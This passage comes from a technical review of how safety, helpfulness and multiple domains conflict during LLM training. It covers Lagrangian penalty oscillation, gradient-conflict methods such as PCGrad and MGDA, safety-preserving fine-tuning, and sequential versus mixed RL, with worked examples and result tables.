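Here $J_R$ is the average reward, $J_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, and λ is a penalty weight that cannot be negative. Training updates the policy and λ in turn, raising λ while the policy is too harmful and lowering it while the policy is safer than the limit requires.

Dai and colleagues applied this method to Alpaca-7B in three rounds, and the share of harmful answers fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. New preference data and, from the second round, new adversarial prompts also contributed to the drop. A separate experiment tested the changing penalty weight λ more directly by comparing it with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low fixed weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the changing λ.

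This method's weakness is that λ responds to how harmful the policy is now, not to how that harmfulness is changing. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates the problem with a policy that chooses between two answers. The risky answer earns a reward of 1 and the safe answer earns 0, but the policy may give the risky answer at most 30% of the time. The reference model already gives the risky answer exactly 30% of the time, which is the best solution. At λ = 1, the penalty cancels the extra reward for the risky answer.

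The following calculation uses their problem, step size of 0.6 and weak KL penalty. It starts from the reference model with λ = 0 and updates the policy's log-odds and λ in turn.

| Update | Risky answers | λ | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 | With no penalty, risky answers become more common |
| 5 | 75% | 0.99 | λ is about right, but keeps rising because the policy is over the limit |
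| 10 | 38% | 1.86 | The penalty is too strong, and the policy goes far below the limit |
| 18 | 5% | 0.96 | λ is about right again, but keeps falling |
| 25 | 30% | 0.30 | The penalty is too weak, and risky answers increase again |
| 30 | 62% | 1.01 | The second peak is lower than the first |

The policy and λ are each about right at some point, but never at the same time. MAXRIGHT's swings may have a similar cause, since it also selected updates using outdated information about the model.

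Over the first 25 updates, the average share of risky answers is 32%, close to the limit. The usual guarantees for this kind of method cover only such averages. Li and colleagues point out that a guarantee on the average is not enough for a developer, who deploys the model from the last update.

In the calculation above, the swings near the solution shrink by about 30% per cycle, because each λ update uses the newest policy and the KL penalty damps them. If both updates use the previous values instead, the swings grow by about two-thirds per cycle. In the run that Li and colleagues plot, the standard method never settles on this problem.

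### Damping or fixing the penalty

Li and colleagues update λ using a prediction of its next gradient, $2g_t - g_{t-1}$, where $g_t$ is the current gradient and $g_{t-1}$ is the previous one. Suppose the cost was 0.8 above the limit at the last update and is 0.5 above it now. The predicted gradient is 2 × 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2, so λ rises more slowly than it would with the current gradient of 0.5. If the cost then falls to 0.2 above the limit, the predicted gradient is −0.1, and λ starts to fall before the cost reaches the limit.

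They prove that, for a version that corrects both the policy and λ, the final policy converges to the best solution at a geometric rate, provided training can freely adjust the probability of every answer. For a neural network, they prove only that the final policy gets close to the best solution, under further assumptions.

They also tested the correction to λ on Alpaca-7B, with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The corrected run met the safety limit and kept a competitive reward, while the standard run ended with worse safety. However, they chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable, and the reward and cost models used in training also scored the results. The experiment shows that the correction can help when λ oscillates, but it doesn't measure how often λ oscillates at ordinary settings.

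Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, stop updating λ altogether. They maximize

$$J_R(\theta) - \lambda \max(J_C(\theta), 0),$$

with a fixed λ, so the penalty applies only when the average cost is over the limit. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε whenever λ is at least R/ε. For example, with rewards of up to 10, λ = 20 keeps the excess to 0.5 or less. The guarantee assumes that training finds the best policy, which RL on a language model may not do.

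Pandit and colleagues also trained a new cost model, because they found that the Safe RLHF one often gave high costs to harmless answers containing words such as "dangerous". They then tested each change alone and both together, with human evaluators judging the answers.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe answers | Safe and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Changing λ | 64.0% | 59.2% |
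| Safe RLHF | Fixed λ | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Changing λ | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Fixed λ | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The fixed penalty helped with both cost models, but much more with the new one. A strong penalty is probably less useful when the cost model often mistakes safe answers for harmful ones. These figures describe only the final models, so the improvement could come from a stronger penalty rather than less oscillation.

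The fixed penalty here works differently from the one Dai and colleagues used, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict their finding that fixed weights did worse. Their penalty kept rewarding lower costs even when the policy was already safe enough, whereas this one disappears below the limit. The developer still has to choose λ. At λ = 30, all the answers that Pandit and colleagues plotted were on the safe side of the threshold, but many scored poorly for helpfulness.

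A fixed penalty can also make the cost jitter slightly around its limit, because the penalty switches on and off as the cost crosses that limit. Lowering the learning rate shrinks this jitter. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the model frozen and balances reward against cost while the model generates each answer.

### How to recognize oscillation in training curves

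If the schedule causes the oscillation, the swings have the same period as the cycle of phases. With 100 safety updates followed by 900 task updates, the safety loss should fall and rise once every 1,000 updates. A developer can test this by halving both phases, which keeps each objective's share of updates the same. If the schedule is responsible, the period should halve and the swings should usually shrink.

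Oscillations caused by a changing penalty weight λ have no fixed relation to phase length. You can recognize them because λ peaks after the cost does. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks when the cost falls back to the limit. In the calculation above, risky answers peak at update 5 and λ at update 10.

Infrequent testing can hide either kind of swing. If the training schedule repeats every 1,000 updates and the developer also tests the model every 1,000 updates, every test falls at the same point in the cycle and the results may look flat. A moving average over a whole cycle also looks flat. Testing several times within each phase avoids both problems and can also reveal the kind of recovery that Yang and colleagues observed.

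When the swings are large, the final score depends on where training stopped. The model in the calculation gives the risky answer 5% of the time if training stops at update 18 and 62% if it stops at update 30. The cycles that Huang and colleagues used end with the task phase, so their harmful scores come from the point furthest from the last safety update. Stopping after one more safety phase might have lowered those scores without making the model's behaviour more stable. Reporting the best and worst scores over the last cycle would make such runs easier to compare.

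## Measurements of gradient conflict and attempts to remove it

Oscillation shows up in test scores over whole phases of training. Gradient conflict is a property of a single update, so a developer can measure it during training and may be able to correct it before it does much damage. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of two losses, $f_1$ and $f_2$, at the current weights. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them,

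$$\cos(g_1, g_2) = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1\rVert\,\lVert g_2\rVert}.$$

A step of $-\eta g_2$, which trains the second objective, changes $f_1$ by about $-\eta\, g_1 \cdot g_2$, so $f_1$ rises if the cosine between the two gradients is negative. This first-order approximation is accurate only for short steps.

Whether a joint step raises a loss depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as the cosine between them. A joint step of $-\eta(g_1 + g_2)$ changes $f_1$ by about $-\eta(\lVert g_1\rVert^2 + g_1 \cdot g_2)$. The first term is the progress from $f_1$'s own gradient, and the second is the interference from $g_2$. With a cosine of −0.1, the joint step raises $f_1$ only if $g_2$ is more than ten times as long as $g_1$. If the two gradients are equally long, a short joint step cannot raise either loss, however strongly they conflict. In alternating training, $g_1$ is applied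 only during phases on $f_1$, so a long phase on $f_2$ can raise $f_1$ considerably before $g_1$ offsets any of the increase.

### What PCGrad changes

Yu and colleagues introduced PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", in 2020. When $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is negative, it removes from each gradient the part that points against the other and then adds the results. For the first gradient, the formula is

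$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\, g_2.$$

The table applies it to $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and two choices of $g_2$ that have the same cosine with $g_1$.

| | $g_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$ | $g_2 = (-3, 4)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Plain sum | (0.4, 0.8) | (−2, 4) |
| PCGrad sum | (0.64, 1.28) | (0.64, 4.48) |
| Change in $f_1$, plain sum | −0.4η | +2η |
| Change in $f_1$, PCGrad | −0.64η | −0.64η |
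| Change in $f_2$, plain sum | −0.4η | −22η |
| Change in $f_2$, PCGrad | −0.64η | −16η |

In the first case, the gradients are equally long, and PCGrad only scales the plain sum by 1.6, as a higher learning rate would. In the second case, the plain sum harms the first objective. PCGrad avoids this harm but makes slower progress on the second objective. PCGrad therefore matters mainly when the gradients conflict and differ greatly in length.

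For two objectives, PCGrad's result is always a weighted sum of the original gradients. In the second case it equals $4g_1 + 1.12g_2$, so giving the first objective about 3.6 times the weight of the second would have moved the model in the same direction. PCGrad recalculates these weights at every update.

When the gradients are perpendicular, PCGrad does nothing. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) reports nearly perpendicular gradients in DPO training of a model that both interprets and generates images. The two gradients differed greatly in length, and PCGrad left that imbalance in place. All the methods tested scored within 0.2 of each other on how well the generated images matched their descriptions.

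### Why a cosine near zero does not rule out forgetting

A developer might take a cosine near zero before a new stage as a sign that the stage is safe. There is a mathematical reason to doubt this. Suppose training on $f_1$ has ended and training on $f_2$ then moves the weights by δ. The change in $f_1$ is approximately

$$g_1 \cdot \delta + \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H \delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f_1$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Near an optimum of $f_1$, the gradient $g_1$ almost vanishes. The first term is then small at any angle, and most of the damage comes from the second.

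For example, let $f_1 = \tfrac12(x^2 + y^2)$ and start at (0, 0.1), where the gradient is (0, 0.1). A move of 1 along *x* is perpendicular to that gradient, so the cosine between them is zero, but the move raises the loss from 0.005 to 0.505.

This argument cannot explain a cosine that stays at zero throughout a stage. In the example, the gradients conflict as soon as the weights move, and the cosine is already −0.71 after a distance of 0.1. With small steps, the total increase in $f_1$ is the sum of the first-order changes along the way, so if each were zero, $f_1$ would not rise.

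The near-zero cosines that Bhandari and colleagues measured during second stages of DPO therefore need a further explanation. Small conflicts may have added up over hundreds of updates, or noise may have hidden larger ones. If only a tenth of each gradient's squared length is signal and the rest is independent noise from small batches, a true cosine of −0.5 would be measured as about −0.05. AdamW also rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so its step can harm $f_1$ even when a plain gradient step would not.

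In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) report measurements that bear on the second-order argument. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using GRPO on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. The math score fell from 66.5 after the math stage to 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 after creative writing. In a separate joint run, the cosine between the math and question-answering gradients stayed close to zero across the whole model. Within individual modules, some pairs of gradients conflicted consistently and others agreed, so the overall cosine partly reflected cancellation.

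Ding and colleagues then undid some of the changes from the question-answering stage without further training. They selected units that were active in both domains, that the question-answering stage had changed a lot, and that the two stages had pushed in opposite directions. Undoing the changes in about a tenth of the model recovered 57% of the lost math score and lowered the question-answering score by only 0.13 points. Undoing them in 1.3% of the model recovered 20%, while undoing random changes of the same size recovered nothing.

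At the end of the math stage, the math loss curved 4.5 to 7.4 times as sharply along the selected changes as along random ones. This fits the second-order explanation, since a move in a sharply curved direction does more damage. But by the end of the question-answering stage, the curvature along the selected changes had become negative. Ding and colleagues did not measure the average curvature over the whole path, so the share of the damage that was second-order is unknown. They also took the cosines from a joint run, not from the run in which the damage occurred.

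### Interference between successive updates

Comparing two gradients at the same weights ignores that, in practice, the second update starts where the first one ends. In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in 32 short trials on Qwen3-4B. Each trial made one update on math and then one on chat. They measured damage as how much the chat update reduced the log-probability of answers to math questions that neither update used.

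The conflict between the two gradients at the starting weights had a rank correlation of −0.19 with the damage, whereas a useful measure would have a clearly positive correlation. Adding up the conflict module by module gave −0.22. A measure of what Lin and colleagues call backtracking had a correlation of 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.69. Backtracking occurs when tokens in other math answers become less probable after the math update and more probable again after the chat update. A token whose log-probability falls by 0.02 and then rises by 0.01 scores 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, and the measure is the average score over all tokens.

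Three features of the trials weaken the comparison. Backtracking uses the outcome of the chat update, whereas the cosine is available beforehand. The damage was measured on answers that the original model generated, whether or not they were correct, so it may not represent a loss of mathematical ability. The trials also kept AdamW's state between the two updates, so the "chat" update was partly a second math update. If the optimizer starts fresh before the math update, its running average gives the math gradient 47% of the weight in the second step.

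A developer needs to know which tokens may rebound before making the update. Lin and colleagues tried to predict this from the first update alone. Their score ranked a rebounding token above a non-rebounding one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An estimate based on curvature did no better than guessing.

Their training method, OSOL, uses this weak signal. Every update trains on all domains but gives more weight to a leading domain, which changes from time to time. This places the method between joint and alternating training. The software also discourages the model from raising the probability of leading-domain tokens that became less probable in the previous update. The table gives the average score out of 100 over math, code, instruction following and chat. CGPO uses curvature to adjust the updates from each domain.

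| Method | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 42.8 | 22.4 |
| Plain GRPO on mixed data | 43.0 | 35.1 |
| The same with a weak KL penalty | 43.1 | 37.0 |
| Gradient surgery by module | 45.6 | 32.7 |
| CGPO | 45.3 | 35.3 |
| OSOL | 48.2 | 37.4 |

OSOL scored highest on both models, while gradient surgery helped one model and hurt the other. On the smaller model, a simple KL penalty was only 0.4 points behind OSOL. Rotating the lead without the correction for backtracking scored 36.0 on that model, so the correction added 1.4 points, and the rotation and extra weight added 0.9.

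### Protecting refusals from a customer's data

Conflict should be easier to detect when one dataset contains the behaviour that the other trains against. Like Lisa, *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of harmful examples in a customer's fine-tuning data. In every update, it computes one gradient on the customer's data and another on a small set of safety data. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the customer's gradient that points against the safety gradient and adds the rest to the unchanged safety gradient.

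With a safety gradient of (1, 0) and a customer gradient of (−3, 4), the corrected gradient is (1, 4). To first order, the safety loss falls as quickly as it would without the customer's data. AdamW's rescaling weakens this guarantee, because the step no longer points exactly along the corrected gradient.

The average cosine between the customer's gradient and the safety gradient was 0.02 when the customer's data was harmless, −0.05 when a quarter of it was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was. At −0.05, summing the two gradients with equal weights raises the safety loss only if the customer's gradient is more than 20 times as long as the safety gradient. This is plausible for a model that already refuses reliably, because its safety gradient is very short. SafeGrad's safety loss is the KL divergence from the original model on harmful prompts, so its gradient is exactly zero until the model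 starts to drift.

Yi and colleagues trained the 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 on 1,000 labelled film reviews. They added 100 safety examples for the methods that use them. The harmful score is again the percentage of unsafe answers to malicious instructions.

| Method | Harmful score, 5% harmful data | Harmful score, 25% harmful data | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9 | 53.8 | 94.3 |
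| Safety examples mixed in | 3.1 | 37.5 | 94.2 |
| Lisa | 13.1 | 44.5 | 94.1 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 4.2 | 93.7 |

SafeGrad's advantage is large, and Yi and colleagues found similar results with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. But projection is only one of three differences between SafeGrad and simple mixing. With mixing, safety examples make up about a tenth of the data, while SafeGrad gives them their own full gradient in every update. SafeGrad also replaces the SFT loss on refusals with the KL loss.

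When 20% of the customer's data was harmful, mixing scored 32.7, SafeGrad with the SFT loss scored 11.7, and the full method, which uses the KL loss, scored 4.4. The choice of loss matters even more when safety data is scarce. With ten safety examples and 10% harmful data, the SFT version scored 31.5 and the KL version 4.6, although both used the projection. None of the main experiments removes only the projection, so its contribution is unclear.

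*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) found conflicting gradients in a large fraction of updates while fine-tuning a Llama model on the same film-review task. Its method projects only one of the two gradients, chosen at random, so that the same objective's gradient isn't always the one changed. Its safety loss is also more demanding, because it requires the model to refuse even when the neurons most associated with harmful prompts are switched off. The cosine between the gradients therefore depends on the safety loss used, and a low value for one loss may not hold for another.

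### Balancing helpfulness and harmlessness

A developer who wants a compromise between two objectives may not want to protect either one completely. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients. For gradients (1, 0) and (−3, 4), this is (0.5, 0.5), with weights of 0.875 and 0.125. Both losses then fall at the same rate, 0.5η. The shorter gradient gets most of the weight, which is a disadvantage if it is short because its objective has little room left to improve.

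*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rescales the gradients before applying MGDA. The simplest version of the method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length. The shortest weighted average of two equally long gradients is always their midpoint, so with two objectives this version adds the normalized gradients. This corrects for differences in size without requiring a test for conflict.

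They trained Mistral-7B with RL, using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF for both training and the scores below. To save memory, they chose the weights using only the last layer's gradients.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Share of harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 2.3 | 1.8 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.5 | −11.8 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.2 | 13.1 | 99.5% |
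| Safe RLHF | 5.0 | 1.8 | 68.4% |
| MGDA | 7.3 | 5.9 | 79.6% |
| GAPO | 7.5 | 7.9 | 83.8% |

The two single-objective runs show a strong conflict in behaviour, and GAPO found a good compromise. Its lead over Safe RLHF is partly due to the methods' different aims. Safe RLHF is designed only to meet a safety limit, and Li and colleagues suspect that the starting model was already close to it.

The most relevant comparison is with a plain weighted sum of the two rewards. Li and colleagues made this comparison using a version of GAPO with adjustable weights, and gave helpfulness a weight of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. Their method usually did better at 0.4 and 0.6, and the weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. But the same weight is not equivalent in the two methods, because GAPO applies it to normalized gradients and the weighted sum applies it to raw rewards. A finer search between the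 four settings might also have found a better weighted sum.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) works directly with DPO losses, without reward models. Its method, RACO, builds on conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad). It starts from the developer's weighted average of the gradients and adds a correction of limited length, chosen to help the objective that would otherwise improve least. For example, with equal weights, the gradients (1, 0) and (−3, 4) average to (−1, 2), which harms the first objective. Adding a correction half as long as that average gives an update of about (0.12, 2), which does not harm it.

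In a large model with noisy gradients, the correction can favour an objective that the developer gave little weight. RACO therefore caps each objective's coefficient in the correction at the developer's weight. If the weights are 0.3 and 0.7 and the correction's coefficients would be 0.8 and 0.2, the cap lowers the 0.8 to 0.3.

Chen and colleagues prove that if the model's weights converge, they converge to a stationary point of the plain weighted loss, where its gradient is zero. The theorem does not account for noise from sampling batches. RACO can therefore train faster than a weighted sum, or reach a different stationary point when there are several, but it optimizes the same weighted objective. Chen and colleagues report better trade-offs than earlier methods on summarization and safety tasks with Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, so how the weighted loss is minimized may matter in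 practice.

### Conflict in particular attention heads

Another approach is to leave alone the parts of the model where conflict is worst. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, do this with attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens in a transformer. Before safety training, their method, CAST, gives each head *h* a conflict score,

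$$C(h) = \frac{1-\cos(g_{\text{safe}}, g_{\text{util}})}{2}\; e^{\,u(h)-s(h)}.$$

One gradient comes from harmful prompts paired with refusals, and the other from MMLU questions. The terms *u(h)* and *s(h)* are the head's rankings, between 0 and 1, by how much switching it off changes MMLU accuracy and refusals, respectively.

A head with a cosine of −0.2, *u* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.3 scores 0.6 × 1.82 = 1.09. Swapping *u* and *s* lowers the score to 0.33. If most cosines are close to zero, the first factor stays near 0.5 and the ranking depends mostly on the second. Cai and colleagues report, however, that neither factor alone predicts the damage well.

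They sorted the heads by score and trained one quarter of them at a time, changing only the matrices that produce each head's queries. Each pair of numbers below gives the average score on four knowledge and reasoning tests, then the average on three safety tests. All results are averages over three runs.

| Heads trained | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
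| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |
| All, with PCGrad | 59.7 / 89.8 | 74.1 / 77.0 | 38.6 / 58.9 |
| Lowest quarter, with PCGrad | 64.8 / 89.7 | 74.2 / 80.4 | 36.5 / 65.4 |

On all three models, training only the quarter of heads with the lowest conflict preserved more general ability than training only the quarter with the highest. On Llama, training a random quarter was only 3.5 points worse than training the lowest-conflict quarter and left the model slightly safer, so much of the benefit there came from training fewer heads. Each quarter of Llama contains 256 heads, so the experiment also can't show that a handful of them cause most of the damage.

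PCGrad greatly reduced the loss of general ability when all heads were trainable, but it used gradients from 500 MMLU questions that were not used in the ordinary runs. Mistral's MMLU accuracy rose from 47.0% before training to 53.1% after training with PCGrad, so the model probably learned something from those questions. A comparison with training on a plain weighted sum of the safety and MMLU losses would have shown whether PCGrad's gradient projection itself helped. When a random quarter of Qwen's heads were trainable, its general score was 70.5 without PCGrad and 57.7 with it, so the method did not help reliably.

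### Could tuned weights do as well?

In 2022, before most of the work on language models, Kurin et al. and Xin et al. found in multi-task learning experiments that plain sums of losses matched specialized gradient methods when the sums had suitable regularization or well-chosen weights. This finding is an especially strong objection to the specialized methods when there are two objectives, because PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad then all produce weighted sums of the same two gradients. They can have an advantage only if changing the weights during training works better than keeping good weights fixed.

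More recent tests on language models give some support to the objection. *PiKE* (2025) reports that gradients for different sources of pretraining data rarely conflict. Cosine similarities between gradients for different languages seldom fell below −0.1, and PCGrad performed about as well as ordinary data mixing. In the multi-domain RL experiment by Ding and colleagues, joint training with equal amounts of data from each domain averaged 65.6, compared with 65.3 for CGPO, though each figure comes from one run. Lin and colleagues, however, found that CGPO beat plain GRPO on both of their models, but by only 0.2 points on the smaller one. Neither experiment tuned the data proportions in the plain mixture, so both used a weaker baseline than the one Kurin and Xin had in mind.

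Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, using transformers with only about 3 million weights. The models learned to generate a grid of coloured cells from a description and to answer questions about such grids. The experiment covered seven ways of combining the gradients, three data mixtures and three random seeds. Average accuracy over both tasks was 81.4% for the plain sum of the gradients, 82.0% for PCGrad and 81.8% for CAGrad.

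MGDA reached only 69.4%. By the end of training with the plain sum, the models were almost perfect at generation, so the generation gradient was about one-fortieth as long as the question-answering gradient. MGDA gives more weight to the shorter gradient, and its question-answering accuracy was 39%, compared with 63% for the plain sum.

Jiang and colleagues also removed the conflict directly by projecting one gradient, keeping the data and other settings the same. Average accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points, far less than the 3.7-point spread between random seeds. But the average cosine between the gradients under the plain sum was 0.001, so there was very little conflict to remove, and the result is only weak evidence about objectives that conflict strongly.

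They also checked whether conflict early in training could predict the final result. A quarter of the way through, none of the measures based on gradient direction had a rank correlation with final accuracy stronger than 0.15. The combined loss at the same point had a correlation of −0.42 and takes much less compute to measure.

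## Reinforcement learning on several domains, in turn or mixed

Many developers use RL to train one model in several domains, such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Each domain has its own prompts and reward. For example, software can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, but scoring a chat answer usually requires a trained reward model.

In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared training on mathematics and chat in turn with mixing the two in every batch. They started with base models, which have had pretraining but no training as assistants. Each domain had about 8,000 prompts, and the standard runs used a form of GRPO to make two passes through them, or about 240 updates per domain. The sequential and mixed runs each made about 480 updates in total.

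The mathematics and chat scores below are each an average of three test scores. One of the chat tests, WildBench, is scored from −100 to 100, so a point on the chat score is not equivalent to a point on the mathematics score.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 |
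| Half-and-half mixture | 58.9 | 38.0 |
| Chat (four passes), then mathematics (two) | 61.6 | 47.2 |
| Chat (four passes), then mathematics (four) | 60.0 | 40.3 |

### Forgetting and rigidity in both orders

The model forgot more chat than mathematics. Its chat score fell from 47.9 to 41.0 during a later mathematics stage, while its mathematics score fell only from 61.3 to 60.0 during a later chat stage. Rigidity was also greater when mathematics came first. Training in that order left the model 9.6 points below the chat-only model on chat, while training on chat first left it only 0.9 points below the mathematics-only model on mathematics.

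Part of this contrast arises because the two single-domain models differ by 44.6 points on chat but by only 6.5 on mathematics. As a share of those gaps, the model lost 15% on chat and 20% on mathematics during the later stage, so forgetting was about equally serious in both orders. Rigidity is still larger for chat, at 22% against 14%. The evidence of rigidity in mathematics is very weak, because the chat-first model did slightly better than the mathematics-only model on two of the three tests. It did worse only on AIME, a competition for school students, where it got 13 correct answers in 120 attempts and the mathematics-only model got 18.

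The length of the stages mattered too. After four passes of chat training, the chat score was 50.7. Two passes of mathematics training lowered it to 47.2, and four passes lowered it to 40.3.

Mixing the domains did not avoid the problem. The half-and-half mixture scored lower than the chat-first run on both measures. A larger share of mathematics prompts raised the mathematics score, but even a mixture with 90% mathematics scored lower than the mathematics-only model. No run returned to a domain after leaving it, so the experiment doesn't show whether alternating in shorter phases would have preserved more of the performance in both domains.

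### Unequal KL penalties

Cai and colleagues reset the reference model at the start of each stage in the sequential runs but kept it fixed at the base model in the mixed runs. They set the KL penalty weight to 0.001 for chat and for mixed training, and to zero in the main mathematics stages.

These settings alone could produce some of the differences. The mixed runs were trained with a penalty for departing from the base model, even on mathematics prompts, while the mathematics-only run had no such penalty. This may have reduced the mixed runs' performance on mathematics, including that of the run with 90% mathematics prompts.

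The penalties could also help explain the effect of order. When chat came second, the penalty discouraged departures from the mathematics-trained model, which would tend to preserve mathematics and slow the learning of chat. When mathematics came second, no penalty protected chat. The penalty's weight was small (0.001), so these effects may be weak. Repeating the runs with the same penalty in every stage would show how much the penalties matter.

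### The entropy explanation

Cai and colleagues explain the effect of order by the model's entropy, which measures its uncertainty about the next token:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v).$$

Here *p(v)* is the probability of token *v*. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and about 0.69 when two tokens have half each. A model with low entropy samples fewer different answers, and RL can reinforce only the answers that the model samples, so training may miss better ones.

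Mathematics training usually lowered entropy, and chat training raised it. When chat came second, the model had lower entropy on chat prompts than a model trained only on chat. When mathematics came second, the model began that stage with higher entropy, which should help it explore. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the domains that keep entropy high.

Their measurements fit this explanation, but they did not vary entropy while holding everything else fixed. The recommendation also fails on their other model, Llama-3.1-8B. Its chat score was 29.2 after chat training alone and 31.0 when mathematics came first, so mathematics caused no rigidity in chat. When mathematics came second, the model forgot so much that its chat score was −0.1.

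*When Domains Interact* (2026) compares all six orders of training on mathematics, science and logic, and repeats the comparison with puzzles in place of logic. In both comparisons, the orders with mathematics before science did better. The worst order was science, then mathematics, then logic, with an average accuracy of about 56%. Order can matter, but a good order for one model or set of domains may be a poor one for another.

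The reward used in the first stage also affects how well its gains survive later training. When Cai and colleagues rewarded only correct answers in mathematics, the mathematics score dropped sharply during the later chat stage. They then required the model to put its reasoning and its final response between fixed tags in the right order. With this rule, the mathematics score started lower but kept rising during the chat stage.

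### Modular Gradient Surgery

During mixed training, the mathematics and chat gradients often conflicted, and their magnitudes differed. The amount of conflict varied between modules, such as the attention and feed-forward blocks of each layer. Cai and colleagues therefore apply PCGrad, which removes the conflicting part of each gradient, to each module separately. They call this Modular Gradient Surgery.

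If the inner product of the two gradients is −1 in one module and +2 in another, the total is +1, so ordinary PCGrad leaves the conflict in the first module. If they are −3 and +1, the total is −2, so ordinary PCGrad changes the gradients in both modules, although the domains agree in the second. In both cases, the modular version changes only the gradients in the first module. The projections took about 163 seconds in a training run of about 30 hours.

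The next table gives averages over 11 tests, which cover mathematics, chat, instruction following, and general knowledge and reasoning. The last two columns show results with instruction following added as a third training domain.

| Mixed training | Qwen, two domains | Llama, two domains | Qwen, three domains | Llama, three domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40.4 | 25.9 | 44.6 | 27.3 |
| Ordinary PCGrad | 44.2 | 30.1 | 43.0 | 30.3 |
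| Modular Gradient Surgery | 44.9 | 30.2 | 45.0 | 32.6 |

With two domains, the modular method gained 4.5 points on Qwen and 4.3 on Llama, but ordinary PCGrad achieved most of that improvement. About two-thirds of the gain on Qwen came from one chat test, AlpacaEval, where the model's win rate rose from 26.2% to 59.3%.

When Cai and colleagues added instruction-following prompts as a third domain, the modular method's gain on Qwen shrank to 0.4 points because plain mixing did much better, with its chat score rising from 38.0 to 49.3. Plain mixing's low chat score with two domains may therefore be partly due to chance or the particular mixture, and not only to a lasting conflict between mathematics and chat. The gain on Llama grew to 5.3 points, which is better evidence for the modular method. Repeated runs would show how much of either gain is noise.

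### Four stages of training for an agent

The sequential experiment in *ACLArena* trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, then on answering questions with a search engine, then on customer service for an online shop, and finally on following precise instructions. The mathematics and instruction stages used only RL. The search and customer service stages began with a supervised warm-up, because the base model could not yet use the tools they required, and continued with RL.

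The table shows one test for each domain. The last row is a separate model that trained only on instruction following.

| Model | Mathematics (AIME 2026) | Search (Natural Questions) | E-commerce (τ³-Retail) | Instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| After mathematics | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| After search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| After e-commerce | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
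| After instruction following | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| Instruction following only | 0.0 | 26.4 | 4.6 | 86.2 |

The model lost little of its mathematics ability during search training, but e-commerce training lowered both its mathematics and search scores to about the base model's level. The final stage restored part of each. The model also showed some rigidity on search, scoring 45.2 in the sequence, compared with 49.9 for a model trained only on search. It showed none on e-commerce, where it scored 34.0 in the sequence and a model trained only on e-commerce scored 33.2.

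The experiment used one fixed order and had no mixed run, so it can't show whether another schedule would have done better. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) cites this kind of erosion between stages as a reason to train on four domains throughout RL.

### Suppressed and erased behaviour

A test score can fall because the model has lost an ability or because it has stopped using it. For example, a model that has learned to answer every request with a tool call could fail a mathematics test that it still has the ability to pass. If the score recovers during a later stage that doesn't include training on the old domain, the ability was probably suppressed rather than completely erased.

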